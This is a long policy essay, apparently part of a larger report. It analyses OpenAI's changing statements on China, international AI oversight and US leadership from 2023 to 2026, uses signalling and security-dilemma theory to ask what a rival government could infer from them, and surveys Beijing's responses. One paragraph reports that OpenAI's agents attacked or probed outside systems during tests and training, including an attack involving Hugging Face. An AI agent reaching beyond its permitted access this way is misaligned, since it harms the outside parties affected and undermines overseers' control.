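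R1 did change OpenAI's commercial position. Altman called it impressive, and within days he predicted that OpenAI would keep producing better models but with a smaller lead. That August, as Stan notes, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models in years.

Two analysts who spoke to GZERO Media for *Inside the fight to shape Trump's AI policy* thought OpenAI's real concern was its market position. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group called the emphasis on Chinese models a "competitive play", because cheap open models forced OpenAI to lower prices. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said OpenAI was using a national security narrative for commercial goals. Cole McFaul, a researcher at Georgetown University, agreed with much of what OpenAI proposed but worried that some of the most influential advocates had the most to gain.

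NonZero Newsletter proposed a test of this suspicion. It predicted that the companies that stressed the Chinese threat most would also ask for the most government help, and had ChatGPT rank the 2025 submissions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on both measures. With only three companies, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six, so even a perfect match would prove little. Anthropic also fits the theory poorly, because it was as alarmed about China as OpenAI but didn't ask for preemption.

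The threat from DeepSeek could be real and still be good for OpenAI's business. DeepSeek's R1 model explains the urgency of OpenAI's March 2025 letter and its attacks on DeepSeek, but most of the letter's requests predated R1.

### Did Altman change his mind?

OpenAI has given one account of how its thinking changed, though it concerned safety rather than China. In a March 2025 post, days before Lehane's letter, the company suggested that it had once been too cautious because many of its safety and policy staff expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expected gradual progress. If progress is gradual, the company could learn from each release and would see less need for an official to approve models beforehand.

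Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. Altman was already defending gradual release in 2023, when he asked the Senate for licences and a world agency. Expecting gradual progress evidently did not stop him from wanting an agency then, so it can't be the whole reason he stopped asking for one.

The evidence that Altman always wanted America to lead is stronger. He told the Senate so in May 2023, and he reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017. He made the same underlying argument before OpenAI existed, writing to Elon Musk in May 2015 that if someone was going to build powerful AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

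In the 2024 op-ed, Altman reasons much as he did in 2015, but with authoritarian governments as the rival instead of Google. He argues that someone will build AI anyway, and that the right people must build it first because the alternative is worse. Since he has reasoned this way since 2015, it is more likely that he changed his emphasis than his beliefs, though this doesn't explain the timing.

It also doesn't explain why Altman, who wanted American leadership in both 2023 and 2025, had dropped his calls for licences and an inspector by 2025. He told senators that requiring approval before release would do more harm than good, and he may have sincerely come to believe that. But he had at least as much reason to be sincere in 2023, when the same requirement would have applied only to models OpenAI hadn't built yet.

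### Different audiences

The statements differed fairly consistently by audience. Lehane's letters and Altman's testimony went to American officials and called for American leadership. Altman also spoke to foreign or international audiences in Beijing, New Delhi and at the Security Council, and press accounts of those speeches do not mention him calling for it. In his Financial Times article, however, he told an international readership that the United States should lead the forum.

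Altman's 2023 Senate testimony only partly fits the pattern. He called for American leadership, as expected, but he also asked for rules that would one day bind his company, and he said little about China when he could have said much more. That week, Representative Mike Gallagher named "allowing China to win the AI race" as the overall risk, ahead of losing control of the technology, according to Fox News' *Lawmakers reveal AI concerns over 'future of humanity'*.

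In 2023, Altman proposed rules for AI at a Senate hearing that a Democrat had called to discuss them. When he returned in May 2025, a different party was in power, as Tech Brew pointed out, and a Republican had called a hearing about winning the AI race. This time Altman explained how rules could make the United States lose that race. Since both audiences were American senators, his tone seems to have depended less on his audience's nationality than on what the people in charge wanted to discuss.

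Altman appealed to each audience's interests, but that does not mean he deceived them, and much of what he told each one was compatible with what he told the others. By August 2026 he was "trying to occupy both sides of the divide" between spreading powerful AI widely and restricting it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

### September 2026

OpenAI's appeals in September 2026 are the best evidence that its leaders don't simply follow the White House. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, and Altman backed Amodei's call to pace development. Trump dismissed such concerns, arguing that a slowdown would give Chinese firms an advantage, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). Lehane had made much the same argument against state laws eighteen months earlier, but OpenAI was now on the other side of it.

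The political calculation could also have been a response to pressure from voters, Congress and regulators, rather than deference to the president. AI companies faced criticism from voters of both parties that autumn, and members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills, about half of them meant to reduce harms, according to the tally POGO cites. The Federal Trade Commission had sent OpenAI a civil subpoena. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been trying to win over the public since at least April, when it proposed new taxes and a wider safety net. A company that expects regulation may prefer to help write it. Altman had not broken with the White House, since he also signed Trump's voluntary accord at the end of September.

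Embarrassment over its own safety failures may also have led OpenAI to ask for rules that bind everyone, since its agents had attacked or probed outside systems during tests and training that year. But Altman had asked for an IAEA-like body in February and an international means of slowing down in June, before OpenAI admitted the most serious attack in July.

The timing also counts against staff pressure as an explanation. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI laboratories signed a petition asking Washington for international tools to slow development. Within days, Altman was telling people on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow it. The petition may have encouraged him to say so, but he and Pachocki had published the idea seven weeks earlier.

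In an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman based his case on how rapidly the models were improving, not on the Hugging Face attack alone. He also said that OpenAI did not want to be the only company or take all the value, because that would be bad for "global stability". If he became more worried as OpenAI's systems began to do research, that would fit with when the founders' old idea of a coordinated slowdown returned. But someone preparing to sell shares in a company the public distrusts might give the same reasons.

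### Which explanations have the most support?

The need for chips, power and capital is the most likely explanation for the 2024 op-ed, because it became acute in the preceding months and matches what Altman asked for. His belief in American leadership is better documented than any other motive, but he held it throughout, so it is mainly background to the others.

Washington politics is the next strongest explanation. It cannot account for the op-ed's date, but it best explains why Lehane was so much harsher in 2025 than Altman had been eight months earlier. The wish to avoid regulation explains the details of OpenAI's requests but little of their timing. The staff changes came at about the right time, but nobody has shown that they altered any of the texts. Chinese competition made the 2025 letters more urgent but did not start the shift. A sincere change of mind has the least support as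 an explanation for what OpenAI's leaders said in 2024, and rather more for what they said in 2026.

| Explanation, from most to least support for 2024–25 | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Chips, power and capital | Dated drafts of the op-ed, and OpenAI's messages to the Commerce Department about its chip plans |
| A lasting belief in American leadership, stressed for some audiences | Records of what Altman told American and foreign officials in private in 2023 |
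| Washington politics | Policy papers OpenAI prepared in case Kamala Harris won |
| Avoiding regulation | Internal estimates of what SB 1047 or a licence would have cost |
| Changes of staff | Comments from the people who read the op-ed before publication |
| Chinese competition | OpenAI's own assessments of Chinese models before July 2024 |
| A sincere change of mind | Notes from 2024 in which Altman gives colleagues a reason he had not given before |

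The papers prepared for a Harris victory would be especially useful for judging how much Trump's election drove the change. If they called for American AI to prevail over the CCP and left out the international agency, the election mattered less than it seems. If they kept the agency, OpenAI probably dropped it to please Trump.

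## What could a rival government infer from such statements?

Chinese officials who read Altman's op-ed or Lehane's letter could not see the internal papers that might explain why OpenAI's language had changed. They also had a more practical question, which was whether Washington would keep to AI safety rules if the two countries agreed on them. Statements by American companies are usually weak evidence of that, because a company may have reasons to say the same thing whatever its government intends.

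### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative. For example, a driver who signals a left turn has no reason to lie, because he and the driver behind him both want to avoid a crash. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that the speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it when they want exactly the same thing. But the listener learns nothing useful if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

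*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender cannot credibly report an exact figure, only the range it falls in.

To see why, suppose the danger from future AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only an American company knows the value. Beijing wants its level of caution to match the danger. The company wants Beijing to be 10 points more cautious than that, perhaps because caution would slow its Chinese competitors. If Beijing believed the company's exact figures, the company would add 10 to each one. Beijing would expect this and subtract 10, so the company would add more, and Beijing could soon learn nothing from the figures.

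The company can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. If Beijing hears "below", it chooses the middle of that range, 15. If it hears "above", it chooses 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the company would like a caution level of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to lie. At any other level of danger, it prefers the response it gets by telling the truth. If the company wanted only 2 points of extra caution, it could credibly distinguish up to five levels of danger. If it wanted 25 points or more, Beijing should ignore it. In general, talk can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer, as Trager (2024) says in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*.

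Altman's Beijing address fits the middle case. He and his audience both had reason to fear a catastrophe, but OpenAI would also have gained if Chinese developers slowed down. A Chinese listener could reasonably accept his warning that the danger was worth taking seriously and still distrust his view of how China should respond.

### Signals that cost something

A claim is more believable when the speaker risks or gives up something to make it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to do this. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. A president who promised on television to admit foreign inspectors to American AI laboratories would be tying his hands. If his government built and staffed a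 testing centre for joint use with China, it would be sinking costs.

A signal's credibility depends on how much sending it would harm a liar. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that an honest sender may lose little or nothing, as long as a dishonest one would lose a lot by doing the same thing. For example, a company that opens its records risks revealing some trade secrets if it is keeping to an agreed limit on training, but risks being caught if it is secretly breaking that limit.

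Yoder also argues that reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one, for three reasons that all apply to AI. First, a country that expects to become stronger has a motive to behave well until it does, so its good behaviour now is poor evidence of what it will do later. If superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, a promise of restraint from the country about to build it would be hard to trust. Second, cooperating can make even an honest party more vulnerable. Inspectors might steal model weights, for instance, so a company might refuse to admit them even if it is not cheating. Third, a rival may not know which issue the speaker cares about. Lehane wrote about China, copyright and power lines in the same letter, which makes it hard to tell how much he cared about China for its own sake.

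### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up in conflict even if both would prefer to cooperate. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast or colonies. American chip controls can have a similar effect. Washington may see them as a precaution, while Beijing sees an attempt to keep China weak. If Beijing responds by spending more on its own chips, Washington may see that as a bid to overtake the United States.

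Jervis uses two games to show what each side needs to know about the other. In the stag hunt, every hunter's first choice is for all of them to cooperate and catch a stag. But a hunter who fears that another will chase a rabbit should chase one too, or he will go hungry. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to cheat while the other cooperates. Two governments with stag-hunt preferences could make a joint safety regime work if each knew the other had them too. If Washington has prisoner's-dilemma preferences, Beijing would be foolish to rely on its word.

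A government can also miss the best outcome by leaving it out of the options it considers. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. Altman's "no third option" similarly left out an agreement with China.

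The dilemma gets worse when leaders cannot imagine that anyone fears them. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a country with no plans for aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed that it had none, and said that anyone who claimed otherwise should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". An American who believes that democratic AI threatens only autocrats with bad intentions may likewise treat Chinese objections as proof of those intentions.

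But a government can also underestimate a rival's hostility. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s took Hitler for an insecure man with limited grievances, and that their efforts to reassure him "helped destroy Europe". OpenAI's warnings about Beijing might be correct, but according to the theory, China's chip factories and data centres are not enough to prove it.

### What changes when the speaker is a company

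OpenAI cannot commit the US government to anything. If Altman promised Beijing that the United States would share the benefits of AI, neither the current administration nor the next would have to honour the promise. His public statements also do little to bind him. He reversed his position on licences between his two Senate hearings and kept his job and his customers, so a rival government should expect that he could change his position again.

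A company may nevertheless know or influence its government's plans. Lehane was replying to a White House request, and OpenAI's board includes a former head of the National Security Agency. A rival could therefore learn something about future American policy from the company's letters. The letters had a mixed record as forecasts in 2025, as the fate of preemption and the diffusion rule showed.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied signalling theory to AI in October 2023. It warned that AI companies may have interests that conflict with those of their home countries, and may think about costs differently from governments. But it found that compatible messages from public officials and company leaders can make a commitment more credible. By that standard, a rival should give Lehane's letter more weight when officials say the same thing.

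Foreign governments may not make this distinction carefully. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) suggested that people fit new information into what they already believe, and that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s, while Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa, their agents on the islands provoked each other, and each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders. Lehane took no orders from the White House, but a suspicious reader could easily suppose that a company so close to the government was speaking for it.

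### Three readings of the 2024 and 2025 texts

A rival government could dismiss the op-ed and the letters as lobbying. It would have to believe that OpenAI wanted power plants, fair use and relief from state laws, and would have written much the same whatever Washington intended towards China. The evidence for this is good, since OpenAI wanted several of these things before it connected them with China. The lobbying explanation would be weaker if OpenAI kept making the argument when it had nothing to gain, or gave up something valuable for it. OpenAI gave up little by blocking access from China in 2024, because it had little business there. Altman's reported warning to intelligence officials in 2017 does not settle the matter either, since he was asking for money then too.

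A second reader might treat the same texts as evidence of American intentions. This reader must assume that OpenAI either knew officials' plans or could persuade them, and that it would have written differently if Washington had been ready to cooperate. The government's own conduct, especially its chip controls, is the strongest support for this reading, but a rival that already knew about those controls learned little more from OpenAI. The reading is weaker to the extent that officials rejected the company's demands or negotiated with Beijing while OpenAI was still describing a contest. Both have happened to some extent, with the repeal of the diffusion rule and the September 2026 talks on reporting AI incidents.

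The most suspicious interpretation is that the later texts prove the 2023 appeals were insincere, or were meant to slow China down. These are separate accusations, because Altman could have sincerely wanted an inspector and also hoped it would hold back his rivals. To call him insincere, a reader must believe that he never intended to accept an inspector himself, and that nothing between 2023 and 2025 could have changed an honest person's mind. To conclude that he meant to slow China, a reader must believe that the rules would have restrained Chinese developers more than OpenAI. An equal speed limit for every developer, which was one version of the founders' plan, would have had that effect.

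The founders' threshold is evidence against both accusations, because it would have applied to OpenAI early. Altman also told the Senate openly that he wanted American leadership, so Beijing could have known this before the op-ed. Records showing that OpenAI had prepared to admit inspectors in 2023 would be stronger evidence against the accusations, but a memo describing the agency as a way to hold back Chinese laboratories would largely confirm the suspicion.

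A reader also cannot dismiss the 2025 letters as lobbying and then use them as evidence of what Altman really wanted in 2023. If Lehane wrote whatever would please the White House, his letter is weak evidence of Altman's earlier aims. Jervis describes the underlying mistake when he says that people tend to overlook that evidence consistent with their own theory may also fit others.

### An illustrative calculation

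Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much such a statement should matter. The percentages in this example are invented.

Suppose a rival government starts with a 50 percent estimate that Washington would honour a joint safety regime. An American AI company then publicly demands that the United States deny the rival advanced chips. The rival thinks such a statement 85 percent likely if Washington would honour the regime and 95 percent likely if it would not. Its new estimate is

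(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.47.

The hostile statement lowers the rival's estimate that Washington is trustworthy by only three points, from 50 to 47 percent. If Washington is trustworthy in 100 of 200 possible worlds, the company makes its demand in 85 of those 100 and in 95 of the others. A rival that hears the demand knows only that it is in one of these 180 worlds, and Washington is trustworthy in 85 of them, or 47 percent.

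Suppose the rival starts with a 50 percent estimate that Washington would honour the regime, and Washington then adopts the demand as policy. The rival thinks this policy is 30 percent likely if Washington would honour the regime and 80 percent likely if it would not. In 100 cases of each kind, Washington would adopt the policy in 30 of the first and 80 of the second, so the rival's estimate falls to 30 in 110, or about 27 percent.

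The demand is worded the same in both cases, but the policy is stronger evidence. A government that wanted cooperation would be much less likely to adopt it, while a company that wants subsidies and lighter rules would probably make the demand whether or not its government wanted cooperation. The policy also comes from the party that would have to keep the agreement. It still does not prove bad faith, because a government might restrict chips and later offer them in exchange for inspections.

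The result depends heavily on how independent the rival thinks the company is. Suppose it believes that American companies take their lead from the White House, so that a company would make this demand only 40 percent of the time under a cooperative government. If every other number stays the same, the statement alone lowers the estimate to about 30 percent, almost as far as the policy did. The tendency to see other countries as more centralised than they are can therefore lead a rival to treat a lobbyist's letter almost as if it were government policy.

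Repetition can also mislead a rival. Ten such statements from one company's lobbying campaign are hardly independent evidence, because a rival that has heard the first should expect the rest. If it treated them as independent and applied the original percentages to each, its estimate would drop to about 25 percent, lower than after the change in policy.

### What would make the cooperative statements credible?

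The same reasoning applies to friendly statements. If a company would praise international cooperation whether or not it meant it, the praise should barely change anyone's view of its intentions. Altman's appeals in 2023 had this weakness because OpenAI would have lost almost nothing if no government had responded.

An unlikely act can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the rival again starts at 50 percent. Suppose also that Washington would let foreign inspectors into American laboratories only 20 percent of the time even if it meant to honour the regime, and 2 percent of the time if it did not. If Washington admitted the inspectors, the rival's estimate that it meant to honour the regime should rise to 91 percent, because a government with that intention is ten times as likely to admit them as one that intends to cheat.

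Jervis notes that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not become aggressive later, since leaders cannot bind their successors. But inspection can give early warning, which makes cooperation in the meantime less risky. He also recommends splitting one large exchange into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats once.

OpenAI's own staff had worked on small steps of this kind. The company's geopolitics team and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) presented the results two months after Altman's Beijing address. Miles Brundage contributed, alongside people from Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities and think tanks. The paper does not represent their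 employers' views, so it is not a promise by OpenAI.

Participants suggested crisis hotlines, shared reports of incidents, labels for AI-generated content, joint exercises and common safety tests. Many of these are voluntary, and governments could start small and turn them into formal rules later. But Shoker and colleagues acknowledged the limits. A hotline is of little use if one side does not want to answer, as in February 2023, when the Chinese military refused to take a hotline call from the US defence secretary about a Chinese balloon over the United States.

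System cards are the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. Workshop participants found that one of their main weaknesses is that outsiders often cannot check these results, partly because the public gets a modified version of the model that the developer tested. In a security dispute, a developer might exaggerate or understate its model's abilities. Outside access would address this weakness, so the participants recommended joint red teaming, in which people from several organisations try to make a model do dangerous things. If OpenAI had invited Chinese researchers to such an exercise in 2023, it would have risked embarrassing findings. It would also have had to exclude some subjects, because American arms-export rules restrict sharing certain information about weapons with foreigners.

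Shared incident reports would be credible for a similar reason. A company gains little from inventing an accident that makes it look careless, so a rival can usually believe an embarrassing report more readily than a reassuring one. But the rival can't easily tell what the company has left out. Workshop participants did not settle what counts as an incident, why anyone would join, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They thought a trusted third party might be needed. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for common severity levels partly addresses what counts as an incident, but a rival would learn more from a regular exchange of reports that continued even in bad months.

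Some of the workshop's ideas would require developers to give up even less. They could, for instance, share the examples they use to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Shoker and colleagues thought developers could begin with public but hard-to-find information, at fairly low risk. They argued that safety research is separate enough from performance research that rivals could cooperate on safety without giving away their work on performance. This is true of many safety tests, but less true of alignment methods, which also improve products. Sharing such examples would build habits of cooperation, but because developers would give up so little, it wouldn't prove much about anyone's intentions.

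A rival government could best judge OpenAI's 2026 statements by whether their terms bind the company. The pause in September was a sunk cost if it was as expensive as OpenAI said, but a foreign government had no obvious way to measure how much the company gave up. Lehane's support for compulsory federal rules could tie the company's hands more firmly, because a law would still apply even if OpenAI changed its mind. Altman and Brockman's promise not to build uncontrollable superintelligence would be more convincing if they fixed a threshold in advance, let outsiders measure it and accepted a penalty for crossing it. CSET uses the term "installment costs" for commitments that the sender must keep paying for, such as continuing verification and the tracking of chips in data centres.

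All of these steps would tell a rival more about OpenAI than about the US government. The rival could become convinced that Altman would accept inspectors and still doubt that the government would allow them in. Two groups at the 2023 workshop brought up an "IAEA for AI", which the paper called a potentially problematic comparison. Participants suggested giving countries access to shared data if they accept monitoring, but China and the United States already have plenty of data, so this would give them little reason to join.

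### Do governments listen to companies at all?

One could object that governments assess a rival through spies, satellites, trade statistics and counts of chips and data centres, rather than by reading company newsletters. On this view, Beijing learned far more from the 2022 export controls than from anything Altman or Lehane wrote later.

That is probably right about the controls, but it exaggerates how much leaders rely on capabilities. In a 2013 article, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that intelligence services did concentrate on weapons, but political leaders paid more attention to the adversary's behaviour and to their personal impressions of its leaders, including private assurances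 that required no sacrifice. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his view of Soviet intentions, while his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not change his view even after the Soviets made concessions that required real sacrifice.

Counting weapons can also give the wrong answer. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but it invaded Poland in September 1939.

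Yarhi-Milo studied American and British leaders, and the assurances that impressed them came from heads of government rather than companies. Chinese leaders may not respond to Altman in the same way. Still, her findings suggest that a vivid phrase such as "no third option" could influence a politician more than it should as evidence, especially if the politician already expects hostility.

AI also differs from tanks and missiles in that private companies do much of the leading work. An intelligence service that wants to know what American AI can do, and how soon it might help build its successors, has to study OpenAI. It will find the company's claims about its technology mixed with its arguments about China, often in the same document, and must decide how far to believe each.

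## How did Beijing and other governments respond?

Chinese officials have often accused the United States of trying to shut China out of AI, but they have said very little in public about OpenAI's leaders. The Foreign Ministry's complaints about ideological lines and exclusive groups apply to Altman's op-ed and Lehane's letter, but they began before either was written. The responses to OpenAI itself came mostly from scholars, companies and the press, so they are weaker evidence of Beijing's views than a ministry statement would be.

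### Reactions to the Beijing address

Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Its articles are not government policy, but they are a rough guide to what officials are content to see in print. Global Times covered Altman's June 2023 address favorably, leading with his call for cooperation and reporting the proverb he quoted about a journey of a thousand miles.

At the conference, the paper also interviewed Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences. Wang agreed that AI urgently needed regulation. He thought a worldwide rule would be hard to agree on while "some in the US are hyping China threat", but that cooperation might still be possible in some areas. He also urged some nations to give up "small courtyards and high walls". Biden's officials had described their technology controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", so Wang was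 criticising Washington, not OpenAI.

Wang did not question Altman's sincerity. He was only one scholar talking to a reporter, but he saw American politics as the main obstacle a year before Altman wrote of two opposing futures.

Some Chinese researchers took up the kind of work Altman had asked for. In March 2024 the academy that had invited him hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao Qizhi, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. At the meeting, which OpenAI did not organise, they agreed on red lines for AI. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

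### The 2024 access block

In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China to say that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. The API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models and receive answers. China had never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many developers there got round this by using servers abroad. OpenAI was enforcing an old rule, and it did not explain in detail why it had chosen that moment.

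Chinese AI companies treated the block as a sales opportunity. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu offered free usage and technical help to developers who switched to their models. Baidu promised new customers enough free usage to match what they had been buying from OpenAI.

Beijing does not seem to have made a diplomatic issue of the block. Objecting would have been awkward because China's own internet filters kept out ChatGPT, and since August 2023 its rules had required companies to meet security and content standards before offering such a chatbot to the public. The block also helped the Chinese companies that the government wanted to succeed.

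The block was also incomplete. Microsoft said its cloud service would keep offering OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers, which left a large gap if OpenAI wanted to keep its technology from China on security grounds. A Chinese official could have seen the block as a routine matter of the company's terms of service, or as an early sign of the position Altman took in an op-ed sixteen days after the block took effect. The emails to developers were too brief to show which interpretation was right.

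### The op-ed and the charge against DeepSeek

The Chinese government is not known to have replied publicly to Altman's op-ed. Foreign ministries seldom answer a businessman's newspaper article unless a reporter asks about it, so the lack of a known reply doesn't mean officials ignored it.

In February 2025, before Lehane wrote his letter, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally and never would. The spokesperson also objected to stretching the idea of national security and to politicising trade and technology. It is unclear whether the ministry ever responded to Lehane's letter.

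Lehane's main point was that Chinese law could oblige DeepSeek to hand over user data. The February statement would not have answered this anyway, because a promise never to ask for anything illegal does not cover demands that the law allows, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The ministry's complaint that governments were politicising technology was stronger, since Lehane had offered no evidence that the state controlled DeepSeek.

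A month before the letter, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris that the worsening relationship between the United States and China was hurting joint work on AI risks. She was not talking about OpenAI.

### What China proposed in its own name

Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in Beijing on 18 October 2023, four months after Altman's address. The initiative states that all countries should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also calls on governments to test AI systems according to their level of risk and make sure that AI stays under human control. China also supported discussions at the United Nations about setting up an international institution to govern AI.

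Xi's initiative overlaps with the plan of OpenAI's founders, who also wanted an international body and safety tests. But the initiative gave that body no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a model. China has never said publicly whether it would admit foreign inspectors.

The initiative is harder to reconcile with the op-ed. Under the initiative, suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and no one should use AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. Nine months later, Altman said he wanted to export values along with the technology, which is close to what Beijing had objected to.

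China made a more concrete proposal on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that it wanted to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based there. The government also published a 13-point action plan covering computing infrastructure, open-source software, common standards, safety and help for developing countries. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Altman gave a similar warning in New Delhi seven months later.

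President Trump had published his AI Action Plan three days before Li spoke. Lehane had sent his March proposals for this plan, which included a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China must have begun preparing Li's proposal before the plan came out, even though it looks like a reply.

Xi was still seeking support for the new organisation at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. It has no role in the agreements he made with Trump in September 2026, as the two governments described them.

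### Whom did Beijing have in mind?

Neither the initiative nor the action plan names OpenAI, so the link between the company's statements and China's complaints about blocs is an inference, and the dates are mostly evidence against it.

In July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, China's ambassador Zhang Jun accused certain developed countries of building small, exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology. Three months later, Xi's initiative opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. At that time, OpenAI's best-known policy proposal was still its founders' plan for an international inspector.

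These complaints fit American policy much better. Xi presented his initiative the day after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and in it China objected to disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". China had also been responding to talk of a contest between democracies and autocracies since at least December 2021, when it published a paper on its own political system days before President Biden's first Summit for Democracy.

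Beijing was still using almost the same words in 2026. On 16 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive small circles in the field, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026), a China News Service report, described the declaration as an agreement on AI supply chains. Mao was responding to a question about governments, and she mentioned no company in either account.

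OpenAI may have given Chinese diplomats another example of what they already disliked, but nothing suggests that their argument came from OpenAI. China's own rules for generative AI are also ideological. They require services to uphold core socialist values, so a foreign company that wants to sell a chatbot there has to accept the Party's politics as well as its safety standards.

### The Security Council and the Washington summit

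Altman and China's current UN ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke at the same Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. Fu called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Altman also wanted common standards and rapid incident reporting. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share best practices. On this question, Altman's position was at least as close to Fu's as to Kratsios's.

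The Chinese commercial press reported Altman's speech without hostility. Jiemian News' *奥特曼、阿莫迪呼吁联合国及各国加强全球AI安全合作* (2026) summarised his view that technology companies should not make the big decisions about AI alone, but omitted the words that introduced it, "If AI is to be democratic". The omission may have been caution or ordinary shortening. Either way, the article presented Altman as asking for cooperation, much as Global Times had in 2023.

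Mao Ning had already said on 7 September that the two governments were in communication about AI, according to Xinhua's *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (邵 and 冯, 2026). Later that month, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations.

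The two governments had discussed AI before. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they never held a second round under Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that he and Trump had agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It claimed that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry kept to "AI" in its account. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI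 in general, whereas OpenAI's founders use it in a narrower sense.

The leaders left the hardest details open. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu said the real questions were how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end" of the line. An incident could be a stolen model, a cyberattack carried out with AI or a market crash.

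### Has the dialogue met since?

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Altman had gone much further in 2023, when he asked the Senate to make tests before release compulsory.

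Three days later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told visiting American political and business representatives that the two countries should widen their dialogue and cooperation on AI. He also opposed treating technology as a matter of security and politics, according to the Vietnamese state broadcaster VOV (*Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua quoted Xi only as saying that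 the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Until China confirms Bessent's version, it is best treated as the US account of the talks.

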